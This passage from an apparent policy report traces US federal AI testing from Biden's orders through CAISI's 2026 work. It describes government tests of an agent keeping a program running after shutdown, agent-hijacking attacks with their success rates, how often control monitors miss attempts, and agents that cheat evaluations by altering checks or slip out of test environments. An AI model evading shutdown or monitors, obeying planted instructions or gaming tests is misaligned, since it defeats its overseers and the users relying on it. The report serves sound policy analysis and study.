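On 5 June 2026, Trump formally rescinded and replaced Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House called NSM-25 outdated and complained that it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The fact sheet does not mention the autonomy tests. But Trump did not address the new memorandum to the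 Secretary of Commerce, and its public text has no equivalent of the instruction to test frontier models for autonomy before release.

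## 2025: the order revoked, the institute renamed and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but his administration took another six months to settle what federal AI testing should be for. It set out its position in a second executive order, a speech in Paris, a new mandate for the AI Safety Institute, and the AI Action Plan. None of them mentions loss of control, either as a risk or as a subject the government was dropping.

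### What ended in January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. 14110 was item (ggg), the 59th on the list, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code. In the opening section of 14148, the White House complained about diversity programmes and border policy. Because 14148 was not about AI, the revocation is weak evidence of what the administration thought about any one risk in 14110.

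Trump gave a reason later. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a December order about state AI laws, he called 14110 an "attempt to paralyze this industry". (He also wrote that he had revoked it under Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days after the actual revocation.)

Developers no longer had to report their training runs, security measures and red-team results to the Commerce Department. The revocation also removed the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its third criterion, although Biden's national security memorandum still referred to that definition. In March, Trump reported the revocation to Congress under two emergency-powers statutes in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Biden's instruction on foreign customers of cloud companies had probably relied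 on those powers.

The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) put no new category of dangerous models in its place. The only term it defined was AI in general, using a definition from an existing statute. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under 14110 against a policy of "global AI dominance". If they could not immediately undo an action that conflicted with this policy, they had to grant all available exemptions from that action until they could. It is hard to see how testing whether models deceive their overseers would conflict with the policy, and nothing in the order suggests that it would.

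NIST's publications stayed in place:

- The AI Risk Management Framework never depended on 14110. NIST had released it nine months earlier, and Congress had asked for it in a 2020 statute, as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) explains.
- The Generative AI Profile was one of four publications that NIST released on 26 July 2024 to support Biden's order. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework's main web page, still listed it in June 2026.
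- The second draft of the misuse guidance, from five days before the revocation, remained a draft.

The guidance lost some of its force when Executive Order 14110 was revoked, because the order's instructions had tied the guidance to companies' test reports and to safety guidelines for infrastructure. Agencies' own use of AI was still heavily regulated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a September report from GAO, Congress's audit office, identified 94 AI-related requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance.

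### Vance's argument in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of international meetings that began with a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance mainly argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it was taking off. He also suspected the motives of large companies that ask for safety rules, and thought officials should ask whether such rules would benefit the public or the companies. Established companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that start-ups often can't. Vance added that governments shouldn't dismiss all safety concerns, but had to choose what to focus on. The United States then declined to sign the summit's joint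 statement.

The point about large companies has some merit as an objection to regulation in general, but little as an objection to Biden's measures on loss of control. The reporting duty would have applied only to the largest developers, and the autonomy tests were voluntary, so a start-up could have ignored them.

Vance also did not specify which risks he thought people were wringing their hands about. A chatbot that refuses to discuss politics and an agent that evades shutdown can both be considered safety problems, and he gave no indication in his speech of whether he distinguished between them.

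### "Demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It would concentrate more on the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating systems' safety and weaknesses, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). In its evaluations, the centre would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

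Eight months earlier, Biden's memorandum had required the institute to test for risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Lutnick's list has the first three in the same order but omits autonomy. It seems more likely that somebody removed it than that his staff wrote a short list of obvious examples without looking at the memorandum, since the institute had been working from that document for those eight months.

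The table compares the subjects named for testing in the memorandum, in CAISI's mandate and in the AI Action Plan, which followed in July.

| Subject of testing | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Named | Named | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named, for the Department of Energy | Not named | Named |
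| Explosives | Not named | Not named | Named |
| System autonomy | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems | Not named | Named | Named |

So loss of control was omitted but not explicitly ruled out, and the words "such as" left CAISI free to add it. How much of it CAISI could add depends on the meaning of "demonstrable", which nobody defined. The word could mean that the harm has already happened, but that would also exclude biological weapons made with AI. It could also mean that testers can show the danger in an experiment. Parts of loss of control would then qualify, since a tester can set up a simulated network and see whether a model copies itself to another machine. Testers can't show in advance that a model will do this to its real operators, but they also can't show that a terrorist will succeed with a model's help.

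"Demonstrable" excludes speculative risks, much as NIST's phrase "an existing empirical evidence base" did in the Generative AI Profile in 2024, under Biden. But NIST was choosing subjects for a manual, while Lutnick was describing the work of CAISI, the one federal body instructed to test for autonomy. That instruction was still formally in force, but the Secretary's statement left autonomy out. The statement was probably a better guide than the instruction to how CAISI's staff would spend their time, though they still published a research post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

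By late November 2026 the centre had another name, but the focus on demonstrable risks remained. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's sentence on those risks, including its three examples, with "SI" in place of "AI" throughout.

### Covert behaviour in foreign systems

Three of the six tasks on the centre's page concern other countries. The centre is to assess what adversaries' AI systems can do and how widely people use them, and to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in those systems. It must also represent American interests abroad and guard against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation.

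The task on security weaknesses covers "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write sound software for most customers but insert a flaw whenever a request mentions a certain defence contractor.

This is as close as the mandate comes to the third criterion, a model evading oversight by deception. To a tester, a backdoored model and one that deceives its overseers can look alike, because both behave well under examination and badly later. The main difference is that somebody plants a backdoor on purpose, while a model might learn to deceive its overseers in training without anyone intending it. Methods for finding one should help to find the other, and Hubinger and colleagues had planted triggers in their own models to study deception.

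But the task applies only to adversaries' systems, such as Chinese models. If an American model concealed what it was doing from its users because of an accident in training, the centre could investigate it only under its more general task of testing for risks to national security.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, since the centre was to hold AI to national security standards without letting those standards limit innovators. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more positive, saying that the institute's "core mission" continued under a new name with bipartisan support.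 MacKenzie's view is more or less right for weapons and cyberattacks, but it fits autonomy poorly, because autonomy had been part of the mission and was no longer mentioned.

### What the AI Action Plan says about testing

The White House released the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. It consists of recommendations to agencies, grouped into three pillars on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's web page on the Plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists 30 headings. One is about evaluating frontier models for national security risks, one about biosecurity, and one about research on interpretability, control and robustness. None is about loss of control. The word "autonomous" occurs in the three pillars only in connection with drones and a military proving ground. In the introduction, the White House promised to monitor for emerging and unforeseen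 risks, a category that could include almost any risk.

In a section on national security risks near the end of the Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Its examples were cyberattacks and weapons, with explosives added to the usual chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear list, and it also mentioned new security vulnerabilities. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier systems in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in these threats. The Plan continued the voluntary testing that Biden had ordered but did not list autonomy among the risks.

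The White House wants to test American models because America leads in AI, so the risks in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a good reason to measure how much a model would help an attacker, since the attacker may get a similar model next year. It is a weaker reason to measure whether a model obeys its developer, because an American company losing control of its own agent is a problem in the United States regardless of what its rivals build later.

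"May" and "in the near future" also fit poorly with a focus on demonstrable risks. On biosecurity, the White House went further and recommended a binding rule against a danger that it said only "could" arise from AI. Every institution with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen sequences and customers. Biden had begun this policy, but the Plan called for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation". The administration was evidently willing to act on an extreme risk before it had caused harm, and to burden private institutions to do so.

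The common feature of the risks on its list is therefore a hostile person or state behind each one, rather than strong evidence. Officials know how to describe such risks and which agency should deal with them, and that may explain the list better than the risks being "demonstrable" does.

The AI Action Plan leaves the decision whether to publish a model's weights "fundamentally up to the developer" and tells NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models. A year earlier, NTIA had wanted the government to track risks from such models with indicators and thresholds, but the Plan contains no such scheme.

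### What "control" means in the Plan

The Plan does discuss control, in a passage titled "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". There the White House accepted much of what researchers on loss of control say about current systems. It wrote that the systems' inner workings are "poorly understood" and that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes any specific system hard to predict. It concluded that unpredictable systems are difficult to rely on in defence, national security and other work "where lives are at stake", so the government will get more out of AI if researchers solve these problems.

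It recommended three things:

- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, should start a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability, "AI control systems" and robustness against adversaries.
- The government should give these subjects priority in its next research strategy.
- Several agencies should run a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities.

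The White House did not define "control". In this passage it seems to be meant in the engineering sense, that the system does what its operator directs, within limits the operator sets. "Use control" may be narrower. Nuclear engineers use that term for the locks and codes that let only authorised people use a weapon. If the White House borrowed the term from them, it was thinking about stopping the wrong person from using an AI system, which is protection against misuse.

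Safety researchers use "AI control" in a third sense, to mean measures that prevent harm even if a model is actively trying to get around its overseers. For example, a second, more trusted model might check the first model's code before anyone runs it. DARPA could fund such work under the Plan, but the Plan does not require it.

A research programme on control also differs from a risk category, even when both concern the same behaviour. Suppose DARPA's researchers build a monitor that catches 95% of an agent's attempts to change files it has been told to leave alone, and a new agent makes such an attempt once in every thousand tasks. If customers give it a million tasks, it will make about 1,000 attempts, and about 50 will get past the monitor. The researchers have done their job by producing the monitor and measuring how well it works. If loss of control were a risk category, somebody would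 also have to test this agent before release, judge whether 50 undetected attempts were acceptable, and decide what to do if they were not, but the Plan does not assign anyone to do this.

The Plan also covers the two subjects in separate pillars. Control research is under innovation, and evaluation for national security risks is under international security, where the word "control" mainly refers to export controls. CAISI has a part in both, so its staff could use methods from one in the other, though the White House didn't ask them to.

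Supporters of better oversight mostly welcomed the research passage anyway. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) read it as about national security and defence, and thought each of the three recommendations would probably help make frontier AI more secure. ARI put the passage at "the heart of the AI Action Plan", which overstates the prominence of one heading out of 30.

### The revision of NIST's framework

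The Plan directed NIST to remove all mentions of misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction appears under a heading about free speech and American values, next to a proposal that the government buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias.

The instruction calls only for deletions, none of which concern loss of control, a risk the framework hardly mentioned. In its summary of the framework, NIST describes AI risks as "long- or short-term, high- or low-probability", which could include rare disasters but doesn't name any.

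The deletions could matter more for the Generative AI Profile, if NIST applies them there. Among the Profile's twelve risks, information integrity covers misinformation, harmful bias overlaps with diversity, equity and inclusion, and environmental impacts include effects on climate change. NIST had promised to expand the Profile as evidence of further risks appeared. The White House was now asking it to edit the Profile's parent document, the AI Risk Management Framework, for political reasons, and NIST's small staff had limited time for revisions.

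NIST has been slow to finish the revision, and no revised framework seems to have appeared by late 2026. In March 2026, slides by NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks under the Plan. In June, NIST announced on the framework's page that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August its online copy still had a notice that a new version was in progress. NIST did publish a concept note in April for another companion document, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

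A less prominent part of the Plan brought NIST's work closer to loss of control. The White House told NIST to work with industry on extending existing cyber incident plans to AI, so that damage to essential services would be small "if systems fail". NIST held a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report covers harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) reports that by then NIST and two security agencies had also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents during training and testing.

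An agent that breaks out of a test environment would fit under "unintended actions". Incident response begins only after a failure. That is a weakness, but it also means nobody has to decide beforehand whether the failure is speculative.

### The administration's reasons and the objections to them

Industry favored the argument from innovation most. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the Plan's mission to win the AI race by "removing roadblocks" and its attention to the benefits of AI, in comments reproduced by the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents. The administration followed up with a review of rules that hold AI back and asked the public for examples in September 2025, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.

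"Paralyze" exaggerates the effect of Biden's order, which did not require anyone to get permission to release a model. In the Plan, the White House made the more careful claim that 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That is easier to defend, because the Bureau of Industry and Security had already proposed to turn a one-off survey into quarterly reports, and agencies rarely give up a reporting requirement. But even this claim doesn't explain why autonomy disappeared from the testing list. The tests were voluntary, and the administration kept voluntary tests for cyber and biological risks, which impose the same kind of burden on developers.

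Lutnick's preference for demonstrable risks is a better explanation, and there is a sensible case for that preference. CAISI was small, methods for testing biological and cyber capabilities were more developed, and an agency that warns about dangers it can't demonstrate may lose the trust of companies whose cooperation it needs. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, seems to have been satisfied with the balance. In IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, he was pleased that the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously".

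The objection came partly from the right. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that generally favours light regulation, supported much of the Plan in its own *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) but criticised "several high-stakes gaps" where the government might need to do more. One was interpretability and model behaviour, since even the designers of these systems don't fully understand how they work. The White House could fairly reply that it had made the same observation and proposed a research programme. The criticism is stronger on behaviour than on interpretability, because research may eventually explain why models act as they do, but in the meantime the Plan had CAISI testing what they can help people do.

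IST welcomed the Plan's standards for secure military data centres, but argued that private AI companies also need such protection, both from foreign governments and from their own models, which "may pose an insider threat". An insider threat is normally a malicious employee, but a coding agent has some of the access that an employee has.

The Plan recommends that agencies help developers protect AI innovations from security risks, including "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The recommendation treats the model as something to protect, although "others" could be read to include a misbehaving model.

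The third reason was competition with China. In the Plan's introduction, Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio compared AI to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If they are right, any delay in US development weakens the country's position abroad, and a safety measure has to do enough good to justify that loss.

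This argument is strong against measures that would slow American developers and have no equivalent in China. It is much weaker against testing for autonomy, which might take a few weeks before a release, and it may even support such testing. The White House wrote that the armed forces can't make full use of systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. Jake Sullivan had made nearly the same point in 2024 to defend safety work, and somebody has to run the tests an army would need to find out which models stay within their orders.

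## What government testers measured before and after 2025

AISI began testing unreleased models slightly before Biden ordered it to. It and the UK AI Safety Institute had already tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the model was released on 22 October 2024, two days before the national security memorandum. The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December, and they published results for both models by the end of the year. AI has improved so much since then that the scores are mostly of historical interest, but comparing the institutes' choice of tests with later choices shows what changed after AISI became CAISI in June 2025.

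### Two models tested before release

US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how reliably its safeguards made it refuse malicious requests. They asked it questions, ran it as an agent with software tools in a virtual environment, had experts study it as it worked, and tried to break its safeguards, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They compared it with the previous version of Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

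US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects apart from safeguards, perhaps because the institutes received a version of o1 that did not yet have all its protections. This time the comparison models included the upgraded Sonnet. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped AISI with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. AISI named no outside helpers for the tests on AI development.

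| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice-level figure for o1 is uncertain. It is 36% on the institutes' web page but 46% in their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), which is equal to the best other model's score. o1's clearest advantage was in the US hacking challenges, where it solved every problem that any other model solved, plus three more in cryptography.

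AISI tested Sonnet on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them, but it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had software for handling such sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology results. Both institutes found they could get around Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

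In the Sonnet technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or unsafe to release. They had tested a narrow set of subjects in a short time, and ordinary users would probably find ways to get more out of the model than the testers had.

### What the 2024 tests covered of autonomy

Neither set of tests had a category called autonomy. The closest category was software and AI development. The institutes included it partly because one model could help build another with harmful abilities, a danger that Biden's memorandum also covers. AISI tested Sonnet before Biden signed the memorandum, so the drafters may have been describing work that the institute had already begun.

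AISI's own part consisted of nine exercises from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark. In one, an agent had to train a program to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. Sonnet had five attempts at each exercise, and most took less than four hours. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, but the difference was not statistically significant, and results varied a lot between exercises. On one that involved making a language model run faster, the older Sonnet scored 47% and the newer one 10%.

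The UK institute set longer and more varied tasks, and models did badly at the longest ones. Neither Sonnet nor o1 ever succeeded at a programming task that takes a human expert about six hours. Testers who read Sonnet's attempts found that it tended to submit the first reasonable solution without testing it on a sample of the data. In 2024 these results were fairly good evidence that the model could not do an AI researcher's job alone.

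Two of the UK tasks were closer to the memorandum's wording and to loss of control. In one, the agent had to build a fake copy of an AI company's service that would steal users' access keys. During the o1 tests, the upgraded Sonnet succeeded in six of ten attempts and o1 in three. This roughly matches what the memorandum describes as carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously, although the tester set the malicious goal.

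The other task, "Avoid Shutdown", appears only in the o1 report. The agent had to arrange for a program to finish a job after the testers shut the agent down, while an adversary tried to stop the program. The UK institute ran 28 versions of the task ten times each.

| Model | Successful attempts | Versions solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 71% |
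| Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 68% |
| o1 | 11% | 57% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 21% |

The percentages in the last column are much higher because a model that usually fails can still succeed at least once in ten attempts. That column is more relevant to a company that runs thousands of copies of an agent.

Because the testers set the goal, these results show ability, not propensity. Still, the task directly measured a skill that a model would need to evade human control, and the institutes filed it under software engineering and left it out of their public summary. The task was the UK institute's, adapted from one by the nonprofit evaluator METR. AISI had no shutdown test of its own in either report.

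The UK testers noticed one uninstructed behaviour. During Sonnet's hacking tests, the agent sometimes tried to reach websites the testers had blocked. They listed this among the agent's technical limitations, next to a faulty programming tool. An agent may have no way of knowing that a site is off limits, so it would be wrong to read much into this. But by 2026, developers were disclosing it as an incident when their agents got onto the internet from test environments.

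### Agent hijacking

On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, AISI published experiments on agent hijacking, in which an outsider redirects an agent with instructions hidden in an email or web page. Hijacking works because current agents receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single stream of text and can't reliably separate the two.

AISI, since renamed CAISI, used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces and other settings built by researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across planted instructions to do something harmful. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the hardest models to hijack. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. AISI and red-teamers from the UK institute then developed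 attacks specifically for this model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. A model can therefore look secure merely because nobody has yet tried hard to attack it.

AISI also added more damaging goals to the test, including running a hostile program on the user's computer and sending all the user's files to a stranger. Across five harmful tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. Repeated attempts can increase the success rate even more for attacks that rarely work. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

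Hijacking counts as misuse, even if it looks like loss of control to the agent's owner, because another person controls the agent. The model is not pursuing a goal of its own and, if anything, follows instructions too readily. Hijacking is therefore a security failure, and its remedies come from computer security, such as limiting what an agent can do with material from outside.

A hijacking test therefore can't detect an agent that acts against its operator on its own initiative, because it checks whether the agent obeys an instruction the tester planted. An agent that ignored every planted instruction would get a perfect score, even if it also deleted records of its own mistakes. Federal agencies have since adopted this distinction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an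 agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. An action that the operator or an adversary directed doesn't count as uninstructed, so the definition excludes hijacking.

After AISI was renamed CAISI, its work on hijacking grew more than the rest of its work on agents. CAISI analysed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common. MeriTalk reported that in January 2026 CAISI asked industry how it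 measures and improves agent security, citing hijacking and backdoors as examples of threats.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. All of CAISI's full evaluations since then have been of Chinese models, with American models used for comparison.

CAISI began with DeepSeek in September 2025, comparing three of its models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those running on leading American models. This ratio doesn't show how serious the problem is, because DeepSeek's rate would be 12% if the American rate were 1%, but 60% if it were 5%. With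 a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also measured cost, downloads, and how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek's models repeated such claims four times as often as the American models did. These measures have little to do with extreme risk, but they matter to a government that wants other countries to use American AI.

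Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge, mathematics and censorship. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that AISI had used in 2024, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi scored higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, and with 7% when they were in English.

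By April 2026, when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, it was mainly measuring how far the model trailed the frontier, which it put at about eight months. That July it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, on general capabilities, hacking, hijacking and safeguards. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. No publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2, though American closed-weight models held out longer against attacks that an automated system tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in the safeguards test, which had no stated malicious purpose.

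### Autonomy inside the cyber tests

The evaluation closest to the memorandum's idea of autonomy is officially about hacking. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

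| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most cyber-capable American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model could autonomously attack small and weakly defended company systems "when directed to do so" and given access to the network. They cautioned that the simulation had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms.

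To finish this attack, a model has to keep track of a goal over many steps and decide what to do next without help. In 2024, Caleb Withers thought leading models were bad at the first of these. The test therefore measures much of what "system autonomy" presumably meant, and does so far better than MLAgentBench did. It also has some direct relevance to loss of control, because an agent that can take over a company's network could probably get out of a badly secured test environment.

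But the test measures only what a model does "when directed to do so." Like the misuse guidance, it is based on the assumption that an attacker chooses the target.

### Agents that cheat

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman on CAISI's research blog, discusses agents that find ways to pass a test without doing what the tester wanted, even though nobody directed them to. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might alter the check that decides whether the repair works. NIST explained that agents have many such opportunities because they can write and run code, and sometimes use the internet. Other evaluators had already caught models cheating on tests.

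NIST wrote that CAISI built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations and find out how far cheating had affected the results. In every other test described here, including hijacking, the shutdown task and the simulated network, somebody gives the model the harmful goal. Nobody asks an agent to cheat, so a transcript in which it does is evidence of propensity as well as ability.

CAISI's stated purpose, however, was to improve its measurements. Cheating inflates a model's score, and an agency that compares American and Chinese models needs scores it can trust. The same transcripts could also help show whether an agent that gets around a tester's rules would get around an employer's. Cheating on a benchmark is very different from evading human control, and an agent may have misunderstood the rules. But the cheating in CAISI's own transcripts was a "demonstrable" risk that bears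 on loss of control.

### Agreements with companies

All testing of unreleased American models depends on the developers' consent. AISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. According to the standards body ANSI (2024), the agreements gave AISI access to each company's major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on evaluating "capabilities and safety risks" and on reducing those risks. That wording easily covers a model that deceives its testers.

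In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* describes them as covering frontier AI testing and research tied to national security. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Department's new directives. "National security" is narrower than "safety", but it doesn't exclude autonomy, since an agent that breaks into a defence contractor's network is a national security problem whether or not a person directed it to. CAISI's mandate is a better guide than this phrase to what officials intended.

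CAISI doesn't publish all the testing done under the agreements. Anthropic disclosed that CAISI and the UK institute had tested several versions of its defence against jailbreaks before the company released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The GLM-5.2 assessment also includes results for non-public versions of three American models with some safeguards switched off. An interagency group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security among others, is to evaluate models under CAISI's direction. It has not disclosed its benchmarks, and Trump's June 2026 order added a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities.

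### Whether attention to autonomy stopped

The table covers published work only. It includes the UK institute's part of joint tests.

| Subject | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skills | Sonnet, o1 | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| A complete attack on a simulated network | A few related tasks, with no firm conclusions | Kimi K3 |
| Skills in biological research | Sonnet, o1 | No separate test |
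| Refusal of malicious requests | Sonnet | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 |
| Agent hijacking | Sonnet | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2, the 13-model competition |
| General software engineering | Sonnet, o1 | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 |
| AI development | Sonnet, o1 | None |
| Keeping a program running after shutdown, on instruction | o1 and three comparison models | None |
| Cheating in evaluations | None | Search of past transcripts |
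| Chinese censorship and propaganda | None | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking |

The two subjects that disappeared, AI development and shutdown, are the closest to the memorandum's autonomy items and to loss of control. This fits Lutnick's June 2025 list, which omitted autonomy. But the change was smaller than the new wording suggests, because AISI had never published much on these subjects. It had run nine machine-learning exercises on each of two models, and the shutdown task was British.

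Some of the work continued under other names. CAISI now tests models' ability to operate for long periods unaided as a hacking skill, and studies uninstructed behaviour as a source of error in its measurements. The incident practices of October 2026 also cover agents that compromise oversight without being instructed to, but they are advice to companies on preventing and handling such incidents, and don't measure how prone any model is to cause one. CAISI's newest guidance on testing returns to misuse. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in draft on 24 November, is about how much a model adds to what people can do. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI.) NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

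Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI tests unreleased American models for autonomy. The lack of published results is weak evidence that it doesn't. Biosecurity, for example, is one of the three risks that Lutnick named, yet since June 2025 CAISI has published no separate test of whether a model can help with biological research, only tests of whether GLM-5.2 and other models would answer sensitive questions. CAISI probably still measures those research skills and keeps the results private, and it could be doing the same with autonomy.

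CAISI's mandate includes biology but not autonomy, so the staff have a reason to test for biological risks but only permission to test for autonomy. If they measure autonomy only through hacking, they will also miss agents that hack poorly but deceive the engineers supervising them. No test that CAISI has published would be likely to catch those agents.

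## 2026: a cyber threshold, then an accord on unintended access

Federal testers had been measuring AI models' autonomy mainly by their hacking ability. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that made hacking ability the only criterion for which models the government would ask to see before release. On 29 September, he and executives of six AI companies signed an accord that includes a promise about models gaining unintended access to computer systems. By then, three of the six companies had disclosed that their models had done this.

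### Hacking ability as the threshold

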